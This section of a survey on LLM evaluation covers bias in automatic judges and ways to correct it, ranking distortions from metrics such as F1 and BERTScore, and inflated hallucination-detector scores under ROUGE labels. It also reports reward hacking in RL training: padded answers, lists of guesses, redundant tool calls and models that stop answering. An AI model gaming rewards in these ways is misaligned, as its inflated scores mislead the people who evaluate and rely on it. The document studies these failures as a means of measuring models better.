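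*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes several other ways to combine the grades, including one that is easy to calculate by hand. In the sample, people accepted 135 of the 136 answers that the judge accepted (99.3%) and 25 of the 64 that it rejected (39.1%). The judge accepted 70% of the other answers and rejected 30%, so the estimated share that people would accept is 0.70 × 0.993 + 0.30 × 0.391, or 81.2%, almost the same as the PPI++ estimate.

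Researchers disagree about which approach is safer. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because prediction-powered inference can be biased when the human-graded answers differ from the rest, for example in the proportion that are correct. Fiedler found in simulations that PPI++ performed well when the judge's error rates differed between models, while the correction with shared rates could be worse than no correction. Each method fails when its assumption is false, but the assumption behind prediction-powered inference is easier to meet, because researchers can draw a random sample to represent a system's answers. They can't ensure that a judge treats two writing styles alike, and they need human grades from both systems to check. A random human-graded sample from each system is therefore the safer choice for comparing systems with different answer styles.

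## Effects on rankings, error detectors and training

Many papers report an automatic score without human grades to correct it. The score can still be useful if it ranks systems correctly. Its errors do more damage when researchers treat it as the truth to test another tool or train a model.

### When a biased score keeps the right order

Thakur and colleagues compare a consistently biased scorer to a very strict teacher, whose marks are too low but still show which student did better. As the formula for measured accuracy implied, this works if the share of correct answers rejected (r) and the share of wrong answers accepted (a) are the same for every system and add up to less than 1. Two systems with true accuracies p₁ and p₂ then have measured accuracies that differ by

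(1 − r − a) × (p₁ − p₂)

With r = 0.3 and a = 0.1, a true lead of 10 points shrinks to 6. A smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance, so the test needs about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many questions to detect the lead as reliably.

A difference in style can reverse a ranking, as in the earlier example of a terse and a wordy system. Average F1 can hide even a much larger lead in accuracy. Suppose the terse system is right 60% of the time and the wordy one 85% of the time. Correct answers average an F1 of 0.90 for the terse system and 0.45 for the wordy one, as correct chat-model answers did in the study by Adlakha and colleagues. Wrong answers average 0.10 for both.

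| System | True accuracy | Calculation | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 60% | 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Wordy | 85% | 0.85 × 0.45 + 0.15 × 0.10 | 0.40 |

Even if the wordy system never made a mistake, it would score only 0.45, a score the terse system reaches with 44% accuracy. The problem can be worse for questions about dates. Because the wrong date in C scores higher than the correct sentence in B, a terse system that always gave a date one day off would outrank a wordy system that was always right.

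### Rankings in practice

In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), Wang, Cheng and colleagues graded five systems' answers by hand and compared the resulting ranking with automatic ones. FiD, the oldest system, wrote short answers from retrieved passages, while Bing Chat wrote long ones with background information. For word matching, the researchers used exact match for FiD and containment for the other four. The table shows the percentage of answers each method accepted on 3,020 real Google queries from Natural Questions, with ranks in brackets.

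| System | People | Word matching | BERTScore | GPT-3.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 79.9 (1) | 65.4 (1) | 64.8 (5) | 54.1 (5) |
| GPT-4 | 78.8 (2) | 61.8 (2) | 74.5 (2) | 66.2 (2) |
| ChatGPT | 73.0 (3) | 57.9 (4) | 71.9 (3) | 63.0 (3) |
| FiD | 68.9 (4) | 59.2 (3) | 82.5 (1) | 67.3 (1) |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5 (5) | 50.7 (5) | 70.9 (4) | 58.8 (4) |

(The paper also prints a second set of human scores, which puts Bing Chat second and FiD again fourth. The set used here is the one that fits the published accuracy of word matching.)

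BERTScore ranked the fourth-best system first and the best one last. The published figures imply that it rejected 8% of FiD's correct answers but 30% of Bing Chat's, and accepted 62% of FiD's wrong answers but 43% of Bing Chat's. Both differences favoured FiD, whose answers were terser. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, ranked the systems in the same wrong order, so using a language model as the judge didn't solve the problem in 2023.

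Word matching did much better. On 1,938 trivia questions from TriviaQA, it scored all five systems between 7.4 and 8.1 points lower than people did and ranked them in the same order. On Natural Questions, the shortfall ranged from 9.7 points for FiD to 17.0 for GPT-4, and word matching placed FiD above ChatGPT, reversing the order people gave them.

Thakur and colleagues also found that a simple score can rank models well. They compared nine models on 400 trivia questions. Containment agreed with people only moderately on single answers, with a Scott's pi of 0.64, but its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking. That was as good as the GPT-4 Turbo judge's ranking and better than those of the best Llama judges, which agreed with people far more often on single answers. It helped that the systems had similar styles, because the prompts included five sample answers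 and told the chat models to answer just as briefly. It also helped that the models ranged from Llama-2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, since large differences in ability are easy to rank.

Memory systems are harder to compare because they differ in style and are often closer in quality. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranked six of them on LoCoMo by F1 and by a GPT-4o-mini judge. The judge used three grading prompts taken from the developers of three of the systems.

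| System | F1 | Judge, MAGMA prompt | Judge, Nemori prompt | Judge, SimpleMem prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemori | 0.502 (1) | 0.602 (2) | 0.781 (1) | 0.649 (2) |
| MAGMA | 0.467 (2) | 0.670 (1) | 0.741 (2) | 0.665 (1) |
| MemoryOS | 0.413 (3) | 0.553 (3) | 0.589 (3) | 0.552 (3) |
| SimpleMem | 0.268 (4) | 0.294 (5) | 0.298 (5) | 0.289 (5) |
| A-MEM | 0.116 (5) | 0.480 (4) | 0.512 (4) | 0.482 (4) |
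| MemSkill | 0.082 (6) | 0.221 (6) | 0.220 (6) | 0.127 (6) |

F1 and the judge rank the systems more similarly than the paper suggests when it describes a significant disconnect between them. Depending on the judge's prompt, F1 put 13 or 14 of the 15 pairs of systems in the same order as the judge. The disagreement about first place is weak evidence against F1, because the system the judge ranks first changes with the prompt. Nemori and MAGMA each came first with their own developers' prompt, and some of MAGMA's developers wrote this comparison.

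The disagreement is more serious for A-MEM, whose judged accuracy was about 0.2 higher than SimpleMem's with every prompt, even though its F1 was less than half of SimpleMem's. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to A-MEM giving correct answers worded differently from the reference. They report no human grades for these answers, so the judge's ranking could be wrong too.

*What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (He, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) seems to be evidence against an effect on rankings, since it found no systematic difference between rankings by F1 and by a judge. But the study compared four versions of one model with the same answering prompt, so differences in style had little chance to affect the result. The versions also scored nearly the same, with F1 between 0.119 and 0.131 on LoCoMo and average judge ratings between 3.22 and 3.30 out of 5.

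The version with the highest reported overall F1 on LoCoMo had the lowest judge rating. However, averaging the paper's F1 scores for each question type, weighted by the number of questions, would put that version last on F1 too. Because the figures are inconsistent and the differences are tiny, the study provides little evidence for or against using F1 to rank systems.

### Detectors tested on faulty labels

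A *hallucination detector* is designed to detect when a language model has made something up. It gives each answer a score, which should be higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. To test a detector, researchers label a set of answers as correct or wrong and calculate its AUROC, which here is the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher score than a correct one. Human labels are expensive, so many papers instead count an answer as correct if its similarity to the reference reaches a threshold, such as a ROUGE-L of at least 0.3.

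This threshold in effect limits the length of a correct answer. An answer of n words that contains a reference of g words scores 2g / (n + g), which falls below 0.3 once n exceeds about 5.7 times g. If the reference is the single word "Paris", the limit is five words. "The capital of France is Paris" has six, so it scores 2/7, or 0.29, and counts as a hallucination.

A detector that does nothing but count words can then look impressive. Suppose a model gives 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and half of each group is correct. Length says nothing about correctness here, so the word counter's true AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose the ROUGE labels are right for all short answers but reject all long ones. They mark 25 short answers as correct and the other 75 answers as wrong, including the 50 long ones. Counting ties as half, the word counter's measured AUROC is

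50/75 + ½ × 25/75 = 0.83

A perfect detector would give the same high score to all truly wrong answers and the same low score to all correct ones. Because 25 of the 75 answers labeled "wrong" are in fact correct, its measured AUROC is 0.83, the same as the word counter's.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out when labelling errors change the ranking of detectors. Let u be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and v the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, their result simplifies to

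measured AUROC − 0.5 = (u + v − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With u = 0.95 and v = 0.75, true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.71 and 0.64. Label errors that are unrelated to the detectors' scores therefore move every AUROC towards 0.5 but keep the detectors in the same order, just as equal error rates keep systems in the same order. If the label and the detector share a bias, the formula no longer applies, and some detectors gain or lose more than others.

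Length is a common shared bias because many detectors depend on it. One popular method uses the probability the model assigned to its whole answer, which is the product of the token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and a twenty-token answer has 0.12. The longer answer looks much less certain even though its tokens are just as probable.

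Santilli and colleagues tested eight error detectors on four models and four datasets, changing only the score used to label answers as right or wrong. The seven scores included ROUGE, token F1, BERTScore, the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings and model judges. The ranking of the detectors changed with the score. Baselines that only counted tokens or characters did well with labels from word overlap or embeddings, but came last with labels from model judges.

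The researchers also had four people grade each of 450 answers. The model judges agreed best with these human grades, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1, which ignores extra words. The other scores were very sensitive to the threshold, and some thresholds gave almost every answer the same label. The best threshold differed between datasets and depended on how wordy the answers were.

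### How much detectors lose under judged labels

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) evaluated six error detectors against two sets of labels for the same answers, one from ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and one from a GPT-4o-mini judge. The table shows the AUROCs for Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, where the differences were largest.

| Detector | What it measures | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
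| eRank | complexity of the model's internal activations | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | variation in activations across several answers | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | how improbable the model found its own words | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | variation in meaning across several answers | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalized entropy | uncertainty across several answers, adjusted for length | 0.718 | 0.645 |
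| LogDet | spread of the activations for one answer | 0.628 | 0.508 |

All six detectors did worse with judge labels, and their ranking changed. Semantic entropy rose from fourth to first, and perplexity fell from third to fifth. Perplexity's score dropped from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper's headline figure, a drop of 45.9%, comes from dividing that difference by the lower score. Dividing by the starting score, as is usual, gives a drop of 31%.

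Results for the other model, Llama-3.1-8B, were milder. Averaged over three datasets, eRank fell from 0.765 to 0.638, but semantic entropy and perplexity rose by about 0.01. ROUGE labels don't inflate every detector's score, so subtracting a fixed amount from all published results wouldn't restore the right order.

Length explains part of the inflation. eRank and Eigenscore scores had correlations of between 0.76 and 0.89 with answer length. When the researchers repeated sentences in Mistral's answers without adding any information, measured AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. But length doesn't explain all of the inflation, because Perplexity had the largest drop on Mistral even though its correlation with length there was −0.42. This means it tended to rate longer answers as more reliable.

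The evidence for the judge's labels comes from 200 answers that three people graded. They agreed with only 40% of ROUGE's hallucination labels, compared with 74% of the judge's. The researchers selected the sample to include many cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so ROUGE probably does better on ordinary answers. ROUGE's raw scores also separated the judge's two classes fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral, ahead of BERTScore and BLEU. Much of the problem may therefore come from the fixed threshold applied to those scores.

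Making answers resemble the references helps here too. The gap between eRank's results on Llama under the two sets of labels shrank from 0.127 to 0.029 when the prompt included five sample answers.

The two studies disagree about how useful length is. In *The Illusion of Progress*, wrong answers tended to be longer, so the average length of several sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral even with judge labels, not far below semantic entropy. In the study by Santilli and colleagues, length came last. They asked for a single brief sentence, which leaves less room for length to vary. A new detector should therefore have to outperform a simple word count, and the labels should come from a scorer that doesn't penalize length.

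Judge labels can also share a bias with a detector. Santilli and colleagues warn that this is likely if the same language model serves as both the judge and part of the detector. Some detectors prompt a model to state its confidence in words, so an answer's style could affect both the detector and the judge.

### What a training reward teaches

A faulty reward has more lasting effects because it changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model answers training questions, a program scores the answers, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. A common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several answers to the same question and compares them. Each answer's *advantage* is

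(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

The next table applies this to four candidates from the running example and a refusal, with token F1 as the reward.

| Answer | Correct? | F1 reward | Advantage |
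|---|---|---|---|
| A: "May 7, 2023" | yes | 1.00 | +1.4 |
| C: "8 May 2023" | no | 0.67 | +0.4 |
| F: "Caroline did not go on 7 May 2023" | no | 0.55 | +0.03 |
| B: full sentence, right date | yes | 0.46 | −0.2 |
| "I don't know" | no answer | 0 | −1.6 |

Training on this group would make the short, correct date more likely, as intended. But it would also make the wrong date in C more likely and the correct sentence in B less likely. If the answers were scored by exact match against the single reference "7 May 2023", all five would get 0 and the group would have no effect on training.

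### Rewards that are too strict

Exact match fails as a reward when correct answers are rare and the groups of answers are small. He and colleagues initially used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about past conversations, with four answers per group. The correctness reward stayed at 0 for several hundred steps. With F1, it averaged 0.23 by the fifth step and varied enough within groups for the model to learn. They note that earlier work used exact match with groups of about 128, where at least one answer is much more likely to match.

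Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B to search Wikipedia and answer questions that require several facts, with five answers per group. Only the reward differed: exact match, F1, or F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for any answer in the right format. They used three random seeds per reward and tested on seven benchmarks. The table shows average exact match for the best checkpoint within the first 180 steps.

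| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with a minimum for format | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |
| F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |

All three rewards improved on the untrained model's score of 0.092, but training on exact match gave the worst results, even on exact match itself. The likely reason is that rewards within a group often didn't differ. Near the start of training, under 5% of answers matched exactly. If all questions were equally hard, only about a fifth of the groups would contain a match, and the model would learn nothing from the rest. Jayadas and colleagues present this as a hypothesis because they didn't record how rewards varied within groups.

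The model trained on exact match also failed to finish more often. On the harder benchmarks, it gave up or ran out of space on 22.8% of questions, compared with 12.7% for the model trained on F1 and 5.0% for the one trained on F1 with the minimum. When it finished after two searches, its answers were slightly more accurate than the other two models'.

The evidence is limited to one small model. If the reward made no difference, the chance of a reward chosen in advance coming last with all three seeds would be 1 in 27, and the chance of any reward doing so would be 1 in 9. One run with exact match also improved late, reaching 0.318 after 310 steps, so a strict reward may be slow to take effect. However, F1 has also worked best as a reward for larger models. *R1-Searcher* (2025) compared exact match, containment and F1 as rewards for a search model and got the best results with F1.

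### Rewards that don't charge for extra text

Rewards based on recall have the opposite weakness. In *MaskSearch* (2025), a model trained on word recall learned to pad its answers with irrelevant information, which hurt its judged accuracy. Adding a length penalty shortened the answers, but the model then listed several possible answers within the limit, much like candidate E. Training with a reward from a model judge produced scores 34.7 points higher than training with word recall and 19.5 points higher than training with the penalized version. The final evaluation also used a model, so part of this lead may come from traits that model judges tend to score highly.

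*ZeroSearch* (2025) describes similar padding in training with a reward it calls exact match. True exact match would give a padded answer 0, so the reward was probably closer to containment. The ZeroSearch developers switched to F1, which lowers the score for every extra word.

The same thing happens when the reward is based on a model's actions. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a model to use chemistry software and rewarded it for the share of required tool calls that it made. The model made 98% of them by issuing 18 calls per question, when about 3 were necessary. Half of the calls were repeats, and in 97% of attempts the model used up its allowance without answering. With F1 as the reward, which also penalizes unnecessary calls, the model made about 3 calls per question and always finished.

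The paper also reports an experiment that added a reward for reproducing numerical results word for word. Only 57% of the model's numbers matched exactly, although 92% were within 1% of the right value. The extra reward made training less stable because it often penalized correct results for their rounding.

### When not answering costs nothing

F1 can also fail as a training reward. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained larger search models in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* and found that plain F1 did worse than exact match. They then subtracted 0.1 from the reward if the model didn't search and another 0.1 if it didn't answer. The table shows average exact match on seven benchmarks.

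| Model | F1 | Exact match | F1 with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.429 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.288 | 0.297 | 0.321 |

With plain F1, the model increasingly stopped answering, while the answers it did give stayed about as accurate as before. Xu and colleagues explain that a missing answer and a wrong one both score 0, so the reward gives the model no incentive to answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because exact match also scores both as 0, and F1 at least gives many wrong answers partial credit. Plain F1 caused no such collapse in the experiment by Jayadas and colleagues, who say that nobody yet knows what triggers it. A small penalty for not answering is a simple safeguard, but it could do harm if the model is also supposed to learn when to say that it doesn't know.

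### When BLEU works as a reward

Chang, Kim and colleagues got good results using BLEU as a training reward in *BLEUBERI* (2025), although its record with single answers makes it seem an unlikely choice. They trained models to follow general instructions, mostly writing tasks, and rewarded each response according to its BLEU score against a stored reference. They compared this with training models to imitate the references and with using a *reward model*, a neural network trained on human preferences to rate responses. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

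| Starting model | Before training | Imitation | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

As a training reward, BLEU nearly matched the reward model on the larger Qwen model and slightly beat it on Llama, where imitation did best. Random rewards raised the larger Qwen model's average by only one point and lowered the smaller one's by more than four, so BLEU's scores were a useful training signal. On two of three datasets, the model trained on BLEU also scored higher than the other two on an automatic measure of factual accuracy.

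A small human comparison was less conclusive. Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of responses. One rated the response from BLEU training at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other did so in 52.5%. Both figures include ties, so the second rater preferred the response from reward-model training in 47.5% of cases.

Several conditions made this possible:

- **References similar in length to the responses.** Chang and colleagues checked how often BLEU preferred the same response as users of a public chatbot comparison site. The greater the difference in length between references and responses, the worse it agreed, with a correlation of −0.78. A three-word reference for a full-sentence answer is an extreme case of such a difference.
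- **Good references.** With references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, BLEU agreed with users on over 72% of pairs. With references from a model with half a billion parameters, it agreed on 60.9%, less than the 65.1% from always choosing the longer response. Five references raised agreement to 74.2%, compared with 76.7% for the reward model used in training.
- **A capable starting model and difficult examples.** Llama needed a round of imitation training before the method worked. For all models, the researchers selected the 5,000 prompts on which the starting model's BLEU was lowest, out of 50,000.
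- **Tasks where good answers share wording.** BLEU agreed poorly with reward models on mathematics, where equivalent expressions can look completely different.

GRPO also compares responses that one model gives to the same prompt. These usually differ less in style than answers from different systems, so style distorts BLEU scores less here than in a ranking of chatbots.

Word overlap was a much less effective reward in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), which trained Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on free-form answers. According to a model judge, rewards from two trained evaluators produced substantially better results than ROUGE-L. The models in this study had already been trained to follow instructions, while those in *BLEUBERI* mostly hadn't. Rewarding resemblance to a good reference may teach a model to give helpful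 responses but add little if it has already had that training.

For short factual answers, F1 remains a reasonable reward if the model has to put its final answer in a separate field, as search models usually do. F1 then scores only that field, so the model can still reason at length. *DeepResearcher* (2025) uses F1 for datasets with short references and notes that long answers may need a more sophisticated reward.

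A rising reward during training doesn't show that the model is getting more answers right, whichever reward is used. In one set of runs, Jayadas and colleagues compared three rewards. F1 with a minimum score for correct format reached the highest reward, 0.358, but the lowest peak rate of exact matches, 20.5%, because it also gave credit to wrong answers in the right format. Researchers therefore need to test the trained model with a scorer not used in training, and to read some of its answers for padding, lists of guesses and missing replies.
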